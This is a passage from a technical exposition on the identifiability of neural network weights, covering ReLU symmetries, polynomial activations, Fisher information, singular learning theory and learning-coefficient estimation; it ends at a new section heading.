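### Holding the on/off pattern fixed

For each training example, a ReLU multiplies a hidden node's value by 1 if the value is positive and by 0 if it is negative. We can record these ones and zeros in a table with a row for each hidden node and a column for each example. As long as changing the weights doesn't change the table, the ReLUs multiply by constants, so the network's outputs on the training data come from a structured linear network. The lifting and its kernel conditions then apply.

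There are finitely many possible tables, so they divide the parameter space into finitely many pieces. On each piece, the training error of the ReLU network equals that of a structured linear network. Other researchers had derived linear networks by treating the on/off states as random and independent of the input, then averaging over them. Malgouyres and Landsberg's argument doesn't need these assumptions, which they note do not hold for networks used in applications.

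The linear theorems can only compare parameter settings that have the same activation pattern. Take a network with one input, one hidden node and the output v·ReLU(wx + b) + c, and suppose the training inputs 1 and −1 have targets 1 and 0. ReLU(x) and 1 − ReLU(−x) both fit these examples, but the node is on only for the input 1 in the first function and only for −1 in the second. Each pattern has its own lifting operator, so the theorems describe the solutions around each of these settings but can't compare the two. Two training runs could easily end with different patterns.

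### What can pass through a ReLU

With a ReLU between the layers, the Q and Q⁻¹ that cancel in every fully connected linear network do so only if Q can move past the ReLU, so that

ReLU(Qz) = Q·ReLU(z)

for every vector z of hidden values. The matrix Q with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), which changed the hidden layer of the 2×2 linear network without changing its function, fails this test. For z = (1, −2), applying the ReLU first gives (1, 0), and Q leaves that vector as it is. Applying Q first gives (−1, −2), which the ReLU turns into (0, 0).

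Two choices of z show which matrices pass. If z has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, Qz is column j of Q, and the ReLU must leave it unchanged, so Q has no negative entries. If z has a 1 in position i and a −1 in position j, then the entries qᵢ and qⱼ in any row of Q must satisfy

qᵢ = max(qᵢ − qⱼ, 0),

so qⱼ must be zero whenever qᵢ is positive. Each row therefore has a single non-zero entry, which is positive. Since Q is invertible, it can only reorder the nodes and multiply each by a positive number.

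Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability*, write these symmetries for any number of layers as

Wₗ′ = ΠₗΛₗWₗΛₗ₋₁⁻¹Πₗ₋₁⁻¹,

where Πₗ reorders the nodes of layer l and Λₗ is a diagonal matrix of positive scale factors. The biases of the layer change by the same Πₗ and Λₗ, and the inputs and outputs stay as they are. A 10-10-10 network has ten scale factors to choose, whereas Q gave the linear network 100 free dimensions. Negative factors no longer work either. In the scalar linear network, the weights (2, 3) and (−2, −3) were equivalent, but 3·ReLU(2x) is 6 at x = 1 and −3·ReLU(−2x) is 0.

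This rules out the mixing by Q, but there are other ways for two ReLU networks to compute the same function. For example,

ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) = ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(−x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

for all inputs. The reason is that ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u, and the three values x₁, x₂ and −x₁ − x₂ add up to zero. No reordering or positive rescaling turns the first network into the second. This coincidence disappears after almost any small change to the weights, but a proof of identifiability has to exclude every coincidence of this sort, including those that involve several layers.

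### Reading the layers from the creases

The first uniqueness theorems were for smooth activation functions. In 1992 Sussmann gave conditions under which a sigmoidal network without redundant nodes has unique weights. In 1994 Fefferman showed that the weights of deep tanh networks are typically unique up to the order and signs of the nodes. Neither result covers ReLUs. In 2020 Phuong and Lampert proved that ReLU networks whose layers never get wider have parameters that are unique among generic parameters, which exclude certain exceptional settings. These unique parameters include an open set, so they have positive volume. In 2023 Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick proved a similar result for ReLU networks whose hidden layers are at least as wide as the input.

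Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, point out that the 2023 result rests on a reconstruction method by Rolnick and Kording that guarantees uniqueness only among networks meeting certain geometric conditions, so a network that violates them could still compute the same function. Grillo and Montúfar close this gap by proving that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two nodes in each hidden layer has an open set of parameters that are identifiable among all parameters, up to reordering and positive rescaling.

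Their proof uses the creases in the function, where its slope changes because a hidden node switches on or off. A ReLU network is linear on each region of the input space between these creases. With two inputs, the crease of a first-layer node is a straight line. The crease of a later node bends wherever it crosses the crease of a node in an earlier layer.

Suppose the first layer computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ + 10), and a second-layer node computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 11). For x₂ above −10, the second-layer node switches on along the crease ReLU(x₁) + x₂ = 1. This crease is the horizontal line x₂ = 1 to the left of x₁ = 0 and the sloping line x₂ = 1 − x₁ to the right, so it bends where it crosses the first-layer crease x₁ = 0, which stays straight. If both creases are visible in the output, an analyst who knows only the function can use the bend to tell which of the two nodes is in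 the earlier layer.

The creases also give information about the weights. The function 3·ReLU(2x − 4) is flat up to x = 2 and then has a slope of 6. The position of the crease gives the ratio of bias to incoming weight, and the change in slope gives the product of the incoming and outgoing weights. Only the node's scale remains free if we also know on which side of the crease the node is active. The crease alone doesn't show this, because ReLU(u) and ReLU(−u) have the same crease and the same change in slope. The three-node example relies on this ambiguity. Grillo and Montúfar resolve it with a condition on the ranks of products of weight matrices that almost all parameter settings satisfy.

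The method requires networks in which the creases of neighbouring layers cross and no later layer switches off completely and hides them. Such a network can be built layer by layer, with the creases within each layer nearly parallel and those of the next layer cutting across all of them. The crossings survive small changes to the weights, so the construction gives an open set. At this stage the weights are unique only among generic settings. The exceptional settings produce a lower-dimensional set of functions, so they can't produce every function from the open set. Removing the functions they do produce leaves a smaller open set on which the weights are unique among all settings.

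Some exceptional functions do not even determine which layer a crease comes from. The creases of min{0, max{x₂ − x₁ + 1, −x₂}} are three rays that meet at (1, 0). For each ray, Grillo and Montúfar give a network in which that ray comes from the first hidden layer and the other two come from the second.

The theorem also gives the dimension of the function space, which is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden nodes. A 2-3-1 network has nine weights and four biases, so its functions form a set of dimension 13 − 3 = 10. The three missing dimensions correspond to the scale factors of the hidden nodes.

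Identifiability on an open set of parameters is a much weaker guarantee than identifiability at almost every setting. The open set could be a tiny part of the parameter space, and Grillo and Montúfar list its volume as an open question. They also conjecture that some architectures with a layer of width one have no identifiable parameters.

### Networks without redundant nodes

If a node is redundant, its weights are not unique. For example, two identical nodes can divide their combined outgoing weights in any proportion. Removing all such redundancy makes the weights unique in the networks covered by Sussmann's theorem, but not in ReLU networks.

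Suppose two nodes in the last hidden layer receive the values p and q from the previous layer, whose ReLUs ensure that p and q are never negative. If the two nodes compute p + 2q + 1 and 2p + q + 1, both values are positive for every input, so their ReLUs do nothing. Multiplying by the matrix Q with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) changes the values to 3p + 3q + 2 and 2p + q + 1, which are also always positive, and the output layer can undo the change. Any invertible Q works for these two nodes, as in a linear network, provided it keeps both values positive for every input. A 2×2 matrix has four dimensions, and the usual rescaling of each node accounts for two of them, so the other two are new.

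Grillo and Montúfar show by counting dimensions that smaller networks can't compute most of the functions computed by networks with two such always-on nodes. They consider networks with at least two hidden layers, at least two nodes in every layer, including the input and output, and at least four in the last hidden layer. The functions with two always-on nodes form a set with two dimensions fewer than the full function space. Removing any hidden node from the architecture lowers the dimension by at least three, because the node has at least two incoming weights and one outgoing weight, so smaller networks produce a set of lower dimension than this one.

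The same architecture has one open set of settings in which the weights are unique and another in which they form continuous families, so random starting weights can fall in either. This can't happen with polynomial activation functions, because if one generic setting is identifiable, all generic settings are.

### Polynomial activations and tensors

With polynomial activations, we can see more directly why nonlinearity helps. In a linear network with one hidden layer, the end-to-end map is a sum of rank-one matrices, one from each hidden node. Because we are free to choose Q, we can usually write a matrix as such a sum in infinitely many ways.

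Usevich and colleagues study networks whose activation raises each hidden value to a power r. Each node contributes its outgoing weights times (a·x)ʳ, where a is the list of its incoming weights. The coefficients of this contribution form a rank-one tensor with r + 1 indices, one for the outputs and r for the inputs. Tensors with three or more indices often split into rank-one terms in only one way. Usevich and colleagues use uniqueness theorems that go back to Kruskal to recover the nodes.

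If there is only one output, the output index has a single value and we can ignore it. For r = 2 this leaves a matrix again, and the weights are not unique. For example,

x₁² + x₂² = (0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂)² + (0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂)².

A second output, such as x₁² + 2x₂², can remove the ambiguity. A combination of the two squares on the right has no x₁x₂ term only if their coefficients are equal, which makes it a multiple of x₁² + x₂². The rotated nodes therefore cannot produce the second output.

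For m inputs, h hidden nodes and n outputs, with m and h at least 2, Usevich and colleagues prove that almost all weights are unique up to the order and scale of the nodes if

r ≥ (2h − min(h, n)) / (min(h, m) − 1).

| Widths | Lowest degree that satisfies the condition |
|---|---|
| 3-2-2 | 2 |
| 3-2-1 | 3 |
| 10-10-10 | 2 |
| 2-10-10 | 10 |

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a 2-10-10 network might be identifiable at a lower degree.

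For deeper networks, they prove that if every pair of neighbouring layers is finitely identifiable on its own, so is the whole network. This means that almost every parameter setting shares its function with only finitely many others, apart from reordering and rescaling. Each pair must meet this condition with its number of inputs set to the width of the narrowest layer up to that point. In a 10-2-10-10 network, for instance, the last pair is treated as a 2-10-10 network, so the condition requires degree 10. If the layers never get wider and there are at least two outputs, squaring is enough at every layer. A network that narrows and then widens again has to widen slowly or use high powers.

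### Activations that fix the scale

With the activation xʳ, we can still rescale the weights without changing the function, by multiplying a node's incoming weights by λ and dividing its outgoing weights by λʳ. An activation that sums different powers can remove even this freedom, as the scalar network with weights w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3 shows.

| Activation | Function | Weights that give the same function |
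|---|---|---|
| None | 6x | All with w₁w₂ = 6 |
| ReLU | 6x for positive x, otherwise 0 | All with w₁w₂ = 6 and w₁ positive |
| z² | 12x² | All with w₁²w₂ = 12 |
| z² + z | 12x² + 6x | Only (2, 3) |

In the last row, dividing the coefficient 12 by the coefficient 6 gives w₁ directly.

*Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) tries to extend this to networks of any size without biases. Suppose two networks with one hidden layer compute the same function. Subtracting one from the other gives a weighted sum of terms σ(p) that equals zero, where σ is the activation and each p is the input to one hidden node. If the terms for different p are linearly independent, a term can cancel only with terms that have the same p, so every node that contributes to one network must have a counterpart in the other with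 the same incoming weights.

Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues conjecture that a typical polynomial σ of high enough degree makes σ(p₁), …, σ(pₖ) linearly independent for any distinct, non-constant polynomials p₁, …, pₖ, with the required degree depending only on k. A theorem by Newman and Slater gives a similar result for pure powers σ(x) = xʳ when r > k(k − 2), provided that none of the polynomials is a multiple of another. Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues prove their conjecture for two polynomials, and for any number if the required degree may also depend on the degrees of the polynomials. This is enough for networks with one hidden layer, and for deep networks whose activations increase in degree from layer to layer. Deep networks with the same activation in every layer are covered only for some specially chosen activations.

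The proof requires activations of high degree, at least 299 for ten distinct polynomials of degree one. Polynomials can approximate a ReLU on a bounded range, but uniqueness for each approximation wouldn't by itself prove uniqueness for the ReLU.

### Layers with shared weights

Results for fully connected networks do not necessarily apply to convolutional ones. Weight sharing restricts a network to a set of measure zero in the parameter space of the fully connected network, and a theorem that holds for almost all parameter values could fail everywhere on that set.

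*The Geometry of Polynomial Group Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hendi, Persson and Larfors, 2026) studies networks whose layers share weights according to a finite group of symmetries G, such as the four quarter-turns of an image. Each layer has a filter with one weight for each element of G. The paper proves that, for L layers and a power activation of degree at least two, the function space has dimension L(|G| − 1) + 1, where |G| is the number of elements in G. The network's function determines typical filters up to rescaling and the action of the group, which rearranges the entries of one filter and compensates in the next.

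Activation functions make a difference even in the smallest case, where the signal has two entries and the filter (a, b) turns (x₁, x₂) into (ax₁ + bx₂, bx₁ + ax₂). Without an activation, the filters (a, b) and (c, d) combine into the single filter (ac + bd, ad + bc). The four weights therefore determine only two numbers, leaving two free dimensions, and rescaling accounts for only one of them. With an activation of degree two or more, the function space has dimension three, so rescaling is the only continuous freedom left.

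### Identifying a ReLU network from a finite sample

The theorems about creases assume that we know the function everywhere in some region, but a training set contains only finitely many inputs. Stock and Gribonval represent a ReLU network by the products of its parameters along paths to the output, including paths that start at a bias. These products play the same role as the tensor in Malgouyres and Landsberg's lifting, but they also cover biases and stay the same even when we rescale individual nodes rather than whole layers.

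Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2022), in *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, use this representation to make the fixed-pattern argument precise. On a sample X, the outputs are

f(X) = α(X, θ)φ(θ),

where θ is the list of parameters, φ(θ) contains the path products and α(X, θ) contains the inputs and the on/off states. For almost every θ, small changes to the parameters leave α the same, so the outputs are locally linear in the path products.

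In the example with output v·ReLU(wx + b) + c, the path products are vw, vb and c. An input x contributes the row (x, 1, 1) to α if the node is on and (0, 0, 1) if it is off. When the network computes ReLU(x), the inputs 1 and −1 give the rows (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1), too few to determine three unknowns. A third input, 2, adds the row (2, 1, 1), which makes the three products locally unique. It also distinguishes the two functions that fitted the first two examples, since ReLU(x) equals 2 at x = 2 and 1 − ReLU(−x) equals 1.

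For larger networks, their test fixes one outgoing weight of each hidden node to remove the scale freedom. It then computes the derivatives of all the outputs with respect to the remaining parameters, which ordinary backpropagation can do. If the rank of the matrix of these derivatives equals the number of remaining parameters, the parameter setting is locally identifiable from the sample. The sample must therefore contain at least as many output values as there are remaining parameters. A 2-3-1 network with biases has ten remaining parameters and one output, so it needs at least ten sample inputs. A 10-10-10 network with biases has 210 remaining parameters and ten outputs, so it needs at least 21.

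A much larger sample than this can still fail to identify the parameters. If two hidden nodes are on for the same training examples, a matrix Q close to the identity can mix them without changing any on/off state, and the training outputs stay the same. The ReLU prevents this mixing only if some training example has one node on and the other off.

A low rank in this test does not by itself prove that the parameters are not identifiable. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues also need the rank of α, which has a column for every path. A network with 100 inputs and three hidden layers of 100 nodes has more than 100 million columns, and they leave an efficient way to compute the rank for future work. Their tests also cover only nearby parameter settings, so a different solution could exist farther away.

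*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2021) proves a global result by assuming much more data. If a ReLU network generated the targets, and a second network of the same architecture has zero expected error over the whole input distribution, then under certain conditions the two networks have the same parameters up to reordering and positive rescaling. The theorem does not apply if the error is only known to be zero on a finite training set.

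### Small errors in a nonlinear function

In a linear network, a small output error on inputs that span the space implies a small error in the end-to-end map. ReLU networks can violate this, because a function can be close to zero everywhere and still be very steep in places. For example,

100·ReLU(x) − 200·ReLU(x − 0.0001) + 100·ReLU(x − 0.0002)

is a narrow triangle with a height of only 0.01 and sides with slopes of 100 and −100. Its output is never more than 0.01 away from that of a network whose weights are all zero. Yet any network with three hidden nodes that computes it needs at least one node whose incoming and outgoing weights have a product of about 33 or more in size. If we make the triangle lower and steeper, the functions approach zero while the weights grow without limit.

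Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender proved that such sequences exist at any depth if the first hidden layer has at least three nodes, so no stability bound based only on the largest difference between outputs can hold for all parameter settings of these architectures. According to Bona-Pellissier and colleagues, Elbrächter, Berner and Grohs partly solve this problem by also comparing the slopes of the two functions. With this stricter measure, Elbrächter, Berner and Grohs prove stability for some ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases. Other researchers have shown how to recover networks with one hidden layer from enough random inputs, usually drawn from a normal distribution. For deep ReLU networks, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues wrote in 2023 that further stability results were still to be established, and in 2026 Grillo and Montúfar listed identifiability from finite data as an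 open question.

### Which linear results carry over

With activation functions, the lifting can still be used locally, and the architecture and inputs together must still distinguish different products of parameters. The negative results for linear networks carry over less well, because a fully connected linear network is never identifiable but a ReLU network with the same connections can be.

The same is true of convolutional networks that fail the impulse test. Two adjacent filters with stride one fail it partly because a linear network computes the same function in either order. For example, if the filters are (1, −1) and (1, 1), an impulse produces (1, 0, −1) in both orders. With a ReLU between the layers, applying (1, −1) first gives (1, −1), which becomes (1, 0) and then (1, 1, 0). Applying (1, 1) first still gives (1, 0, −1), so the order now affects the output. Malgouyres and Landsberg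 use the failure of ordinary filters to explain why learned features are unstable in practice, but their theorem doesn't establish this for networks with ReLUs.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee that the filters can be identified in a ReLU network either. Suppose the supports of two filters are far enough apart that both filters could be identified in a linear network, but the first filter's output is negative for every training input. The ReLU then sends only zeros to the second filter, so the training data contain no information about its weights.

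## What does non-uniqueness do to learning and statistical inference?

Non-unique weights don't matter when a network is used only to predict outputs, but they do matter when a scientist wants to estimate the weights themselves, usually with a margin of error for each estimate.

Suppose the scalar network with weights (2, 3) produces data y = w₂w₁x + noise. The noise has variance 1, and there are 100 training inputs with an average square of 1. Least squares estimates the slope w₂w₁, which is 6, with a standard error of 0.1. For most new inputs, the error in the slope adds little to the error caused by the noise, so the network predicts well. But the weights could be (2, 3), (1, 6) or (600, 0.01), and more observations would not help us choose among them.

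No estimator of w₁ is unbiased. The data have the same distribution when (w₁, w₂) is (2, 3) as when it is (1, 6), so any estimator has the same average in both cases. An unbiased estimator would need to average 2 in the first case and 1 in the second.

### Why the usual standard errors do not exist

Standard errors usually come from the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the likelihood of the data falls as we move the parameters away from their true values. The inverse of this matrix contains the variances. For the scalar network it has the rows

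(Σx²/σ²) · (w₂², w₁w₂) and (Σx²/σ²) · (w₁w₂, w₁²),

where σ² is the noise variance. At (2, 3), the rows are 100·(9, 6) and 100·(6, 4). Since 9·4 − 6·6 = 0, the matrix has no inverse, and the formula for the standard errors breaks down.

The matrix has rank one, so the data contain information about only one direction in the plane of weights, (3, 2). A small step in the perpendicular direction, (2, −3), barely changes the slope. Moving the weights from (2, 3) to (2.02, 2.97), for instance, changes it from 6 to 5.9994. If both weights are zero, the rank drops to zero.

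*An Interpretation of the Moore-Penrose Generalized Inverse* (Li and Yeh, 2011) cites two general results about the Fisher information matrix. Rothenberg proved that, under some regularity conditions, the matrix is invertible exactly when the parameters are locally identifiable. Stoica and co-authors proved that if it is not invertible, no unbiased estimator of the parameters has finite variance.

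Software can still produce standard errors by using the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the matrix only in the directions that carry information. At (2, 3), these are 0.023 for w₁ and 0.015 for w₂. A second training run that ended at (1, 6) would give w₁ = 1 with a standard error of 0.016. Both runs fit equally well, but each run's small standard error makes the other's estimate of w₁ look implausible.

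Li and Yeh explain that a constraint on the parameters can remove the ambiguity, and that the pseudo-inverse gives the variances under the constraint that makes their sum smallest. At (2, 3), this constraint is 2w₁ − 3w₂ = −5. An analyst who doesn't know where the true weights lie on the hyperbola has no reason to believe that they satisfy it.

A constraint that picks out one solution is sometimes justified. In Li and Yeh's example, a radio receiver must recover both a signal and the channel that distorted it. Multiplying the signal by a constant and dividing the channel by the same constant leaves the received signal unchanged, so engineers agree in advance on the value of one transmitted symbol. That value is a fact about the transmitted signal, unlike a convention such as |w₁| = |w₂|.

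### What can have a confidence interval

A quantity can have a valid confidence interval if it has the same value throughout the fibre. In the example, the 95 per cent interval for the slope is about 6 ± 0.2, and the interval for the average output at x = 2 is 12 ± 0.4. The sum and the ratio of the weights vary along the hyperbola, so they have no valid confidence interval.

*Sensitivity, robustness and identifiability in stochastic chemical kinetics models* (2011) states a common rule that the number of non-zero eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix equals the number of identifiable linear combinations of parameters. This rule applies only locally. In a network that computes w₁w₂x, the weights (2, 3) and (1, 6) give the same function, but the combination that is identifiable near (2, 3), 3w₁ + 2w₂, equals 12 at the first point and 15 at the second, so we can't use it to compare different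 solutions. The entries of the end-to-end map are a safer choice. For a 10-10-10 network with a full-rank map and inputs that span the input space, the Fisher information matrix has 200 rows but rank 100, and each of the map's 100 entries can have an interval estimate.

An invertible matrix does not guarantee a useful interval either. Suppose we have two adjacent filters, fix the first weight of the first filter at 1, and estimate the entries of the end-to-end filter with independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.001. If the filters are (1, 1) and (1, 2), the formula gives a standard error of 0.0017 for the other weight of the first filter. The interval around 1 excludes 2, which is equally good because swapping the filters doesn't change the end-to-end filter. If the filters are (1, 1) and (1, 1.01), the standard error rises to 0.17. Even this figure is unreliable, because the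 formula treats the end-to-end filter as a linear function of the weights, which is a poor approximation over such a wide range.

The Fisher information can also be zero when the solution is unique. For example, if the two weights of a scalar network must equal the same non-negative number w, the network's slope is w². The derivative of the slope is 2w, so the Fisher information is zero at w = 0. The error in w is then about the square root of the error in the slope, so reducing the error in w tenfold takes about 10,000 times as much data, compared with 100 times in an ordinary regression.

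A Bayesian analysis with a prior over the weights always yields a posterior, even when the Fisher matrix has no inverse. But the posterior need not become narrow as data accumulate. If each weight has a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation 1, the 95 per cent interval for w₁, counting only positive solutions, still runs from about 1.7 to 3.6 with unlimited data. With a prior standard deviation of 3, it runs from about 1 to 6. The prior alone determines these widths, while the posterior for the slope shrinks to a point in both cases.

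### Singular learning theory

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) calls a model regular if its parameters are identifiable and its Fisher information matrix is invertible everywhere, and singular otherwise. Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to describe Bayesian inference in singular models. Its results depend on how many parameter settings fit almost as well as the best one.

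Suppose the weights are spread evenly over the square from −1 to 1. If the true slope is zero, w₁w₂ is within 0.01 of it on about 5.6 per cent of the square, because |w₁w₂| is small near both axes. For the same accuracy in the regular model y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the weights must lie within a disc of radius 0.01 around their true values, which covers about 0.008 per cent of the square.

In general, let V(ε) be the volume of settings whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum. Watanabe proved that for small ε

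V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1),

where λ is the learning coefficient, m is its multiplicity and c is a constant. A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2 and m = 1.

For the scalar network, the loss is proportional to the square of the slope error, so a loss tolerance of ε allows a slope error of up to t, where t is proportional to √ε. If the true slope is not zero, the settings within this tolerance form a strip along the hyperbola, with width proportional to t, so λ = ½ and m = 1. If the true slope is zero, the area where |w₁w₂| is below t is 4t(1 + log(1/t)). The exponent is still ½, but the logarithm makes m = 2.

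| Model | Share of square within 0.01 | Share within 0.005 | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate slopes | 0.008% | 0.002% | 1 | 1 |
| Product of weights, true slope 0.25 | 1.4% | 0.7% | ½ | 1 |
| Product of weights, true slope 0 | 5.6% | 3.1% | ½ | 2 |

Volume matters because n observations cannot rule out settings whose expected loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. The evidence for a model is the likelihood of the data averaged over the prior, and Bayesians use it to compare models. Its negative logarithm is approximately

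n × (loss of the best setting) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n.

For regular models this reduces to the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), whose penalty is ½d log n. With 10,000 observations, the penalty is 9.2 for two separate slopes, 4.6 for the product with a non-zero slope and 2.4 for the product with a zero slope, each up to a constant.

The learning coefficient λ also gives the expected error of Bayesian predictions on new data, which exceeds the minimum by about λ/n. For the scalar network this excess is 1/(2n), the same as for a regression with a single slope, so the second weight makes the parameters unrecoverable without making the predictions worse. As Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI safety*, the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to stochastic gradient descent, which is how people train networks in practice.

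The penalty depends on the true distribution, which the analyst doesn't know. Drton and Plummer (2013) showed this in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, using a mixture of two normal distributions with three parameters. Because the model has three parameters, BIC predicts that twice its log evidence, relative to the true model, falls by 3 for every unit of log n. In simulated samples of 50 to 100 observations, it fell by 2.98 when the data came from two separate components and by 1.62 when they came from a single normal distribution. The second result is close to the 1.5 that singular learning theory predicts.

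We can't simply estimate the truth and insert the matching coefficient, because the coefficient changes discontinuously. In a scalar network, for example, it has one value when the slope is exactly zero and another when the slope is merely very small, and no finite sample can distinguish the two cases. Drton and Plummer's criterion instead averages over the possible coefficients, with weights that depend on the data.

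### Exact coefficients for linear networks

Learning coefficients are usually very hard to calculate, but linear networks are an exception. Aoyagi and Watanabe solved the case of one hidden layer, which statisticians call reduced-rank regression, in 2005. Aoyagi solved the general case in 2024 and extended it to networks with biases in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025). These results assume that the network can represent the true map.

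Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi found that Aoyagi's complicated formula for the coefficient λ simplifies to half the difference between the number of weights and the dimension of the fibre. A 10-10-10 network with a full-rank map has 200 weights and a 100-dimensional fibre, so λ = 50. The table applies their formula to networks in which every layer has width ten.

| Layers | Half the number of weights | λ for a full-rank map | λ for the zero map |
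|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 150 | 50 | 33.5 |
| 10 | 500 | 50 | 27.5 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 50 | 27.5 |

BIC would penalize the 100-layer network for 10,000 parameters. If the map has full rank, the correct penalty is the same as for an ordinary regression with 100 coefficients, and if the map is zero, it is even smaller.

In any model, λ is at most half this difference. Linear networks reach that limit, which is why Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi describe them as "mildly singular". The network with slope w² falls below the limit at w = 0. Its fibre there is a single point, so the limit is ½, but the loss is proportional to w⁴, so λ is only ¼.

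Exact learning coefficients are rare for nonlinear networks. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives closed formulas for shallow networks with quadratic activations, while *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives only upper bounds for more general networks. Other Bayesian work starts from the exact evidence of linear networks. *Bayesian Inference with Shaped Deep Non-linear MLPs* (2026), for example, examines when greater depth raises the evidence.

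### Testing numerical estimates

Because the exact values are available, linear networks are a good test for methods that estimate λ in other networks. Lau and colleagues start from a trained setting w* and let the weights wander randomly nearby, with a pull towards low loss. Their estimate is

λ̂ = (n / log n) × (average loss while wandering − loss at w*).

In a regular model, each direction adds ½ to this estimate. A direction that leaves the function unchanged adds nothing. At a typical setting of the 10-10-10 network, only 100 of the 200 directions change the function, so the estimate should be about 50.

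Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, generated random linear networks with up to 100 million weights and found that the estimated coefficients closely followed the theoretical values. The comparison was slightly indirect because Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest coefficient anywhere on the fibre, whereas the estimates describe the neighbourhood of one randomly chosen setting, where the coefficient could be larger. In a much smaller test, *Learning under Singularity* (2024) reports an estimate of 6.329 for a 3-3-4 network whose exact coefficient is 6, which is below half its number of weights (10.5).

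Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed the ambiguity by constructing weight settings whose local coefficient they could calculate. These included the most degenerate points of the fibre, in networks of up to about 100 million weights, and more typical points, in networks of up to about 10,000 weights. They compared five sampling algorithms, which differ in how they move the weights.

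Every algorithm was accurate on average for some step size, but basic stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) reached this accuracy only at step sizes where many runs diverged. It also underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate points. RMSPropSGLD, a version that adapts the step size for each weight, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes, though it overestimated the coefficient at typical points. Its failures were also obvious when the steps were too large, which helps when the true coefficient is unknown.

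No theorem explains why these methods work. The usual convergence proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient can grow. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that linear networks with two or more layers violate this assumption, since the loss of an N-layer network is a polynomial of degree 2N. In their tests on a small language model, RMSPropSGLD gave more consistent estimates than SGLD, but they could not check the accuracy of these estimates because the true coefficients were unknown.

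### Width helps training and prevents recovery

Extra width does little harm to prediction and can make training easier. Laurent and von Brecht (2017), in *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss*, prove that every local minimum is a global minimum if the loss is a convex, differentiable function of the end-to-end map and every hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output layers.

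The proof that every local minimum is global relies on non-uniqueness. For two square layers, let G be the matrix of derivatives of the loss with respect to the end-to-end map. At a local minimum, GW₁ᵀ = 0 and W₂ᵀG = 0. If W₁ is invertible, the first equation gives G = 0, so the map is optimal. If it isn't, some direction in the hidden layer never receives a signal, and any small change to the second layer's weights on that direction leaves the function unchanged. Each of these altered networks is also a local minimum, so the second equation must hold for all of them, which is possible only if G = 0.

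This argument fails for chains of filters, where training can get stuck because so few equivalent settings lie nearby.

The theorem does not exclude saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss decreases in some direction. It can also fail if the loss is not differentiable. Laurent and von Brecht give an example with one input, one hidden node and two outputs p and q, where the loss is |p| + max(1 − q, 0) − 1. The minimum is −1, but training can stop with a loss of 0 when the first weight is 0 and the weights to p and q are 1 and 0. Moving the first weight by a small amount a raises |p| by about |a|, and any reduction in the loss from q is much smaller.

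The absence of bad local minima doesn't by itself show that gradient descent succeeds in a reasonable time. *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2019) proves that gradient descent reaches a global minimum of the squared error from random starting weights if the hidden layers are wide enough. The required width grows nearly in proportion to depth.

Widening the hidden layer of a 10-10-10 network to 20 nodes raises the dimension of the fibre from 100 to 300 for a full-rank map. The learning coefficient stays at 50, so the extra width is a problem only for someone who wants to recover the weights. Malgouyres and Landsberg point out that having more parameters than necessary was the main assumption behind existing guarantees of successful training, but their theorems show that it makes the solutions non-unique and unstable.

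Some networks avoid this conflict. Laurent and von Brecht cite a result by Lu and Kawaguchi that allows narrower hidden layers if the loss is the squared error and the matrices of inputs and targets both have full row rank. Under these conditions, a 10-1-10 network has no bad local minima, and any non-zero map it represents determines the network's weights up to scale. However, the network can represent only maps of rank at most one.

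### When recovery improves prediction

Malgouyres and Landsberg also argue that stable recovery of the parameters "provides a way to control the statistical risk", meaning the expected error on new data. Suppose the training data come from a network of the assumed form, and an analyst finds other parameters for the same architecture that fit the data well. Stable recovery guarantees that these parameters are close to the true ones, so the two networks must also give similar outputs on new inputs.

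If the training inputs span the input space, a small output error already implies a small error in a linear network's end-to-end map, so parameter recovery isn't needed to control that error. Recovery is more useful when some inputs are missing from the training data.

The network with two spaced filters, (a, b) and (c, d), has four inputs and the map (ac, bc, ad, bd). Suppose the fourth input is zero in every training example, and the first three entries are estimated from the data as 1, 1 and 2. An ordinary regression can't determine the last entry, but in this network it must equal (bc)(ad)/(ac), which is 2. If each of the first three entries is off by 0.01, the prediction is off by at most about 0.05. The prediction would be much less reliable if ac were close to zero, because the formula divides by ac.

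This prediction depends on the assumed architecture. If the true map were (1, 1, 2, 5), the filters would fit the training data equally well, and the network would still predict 2 for the last entry. More training data would not reveal the error unless it included the fourth input.

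## Does unique recovery show what a parameter means?

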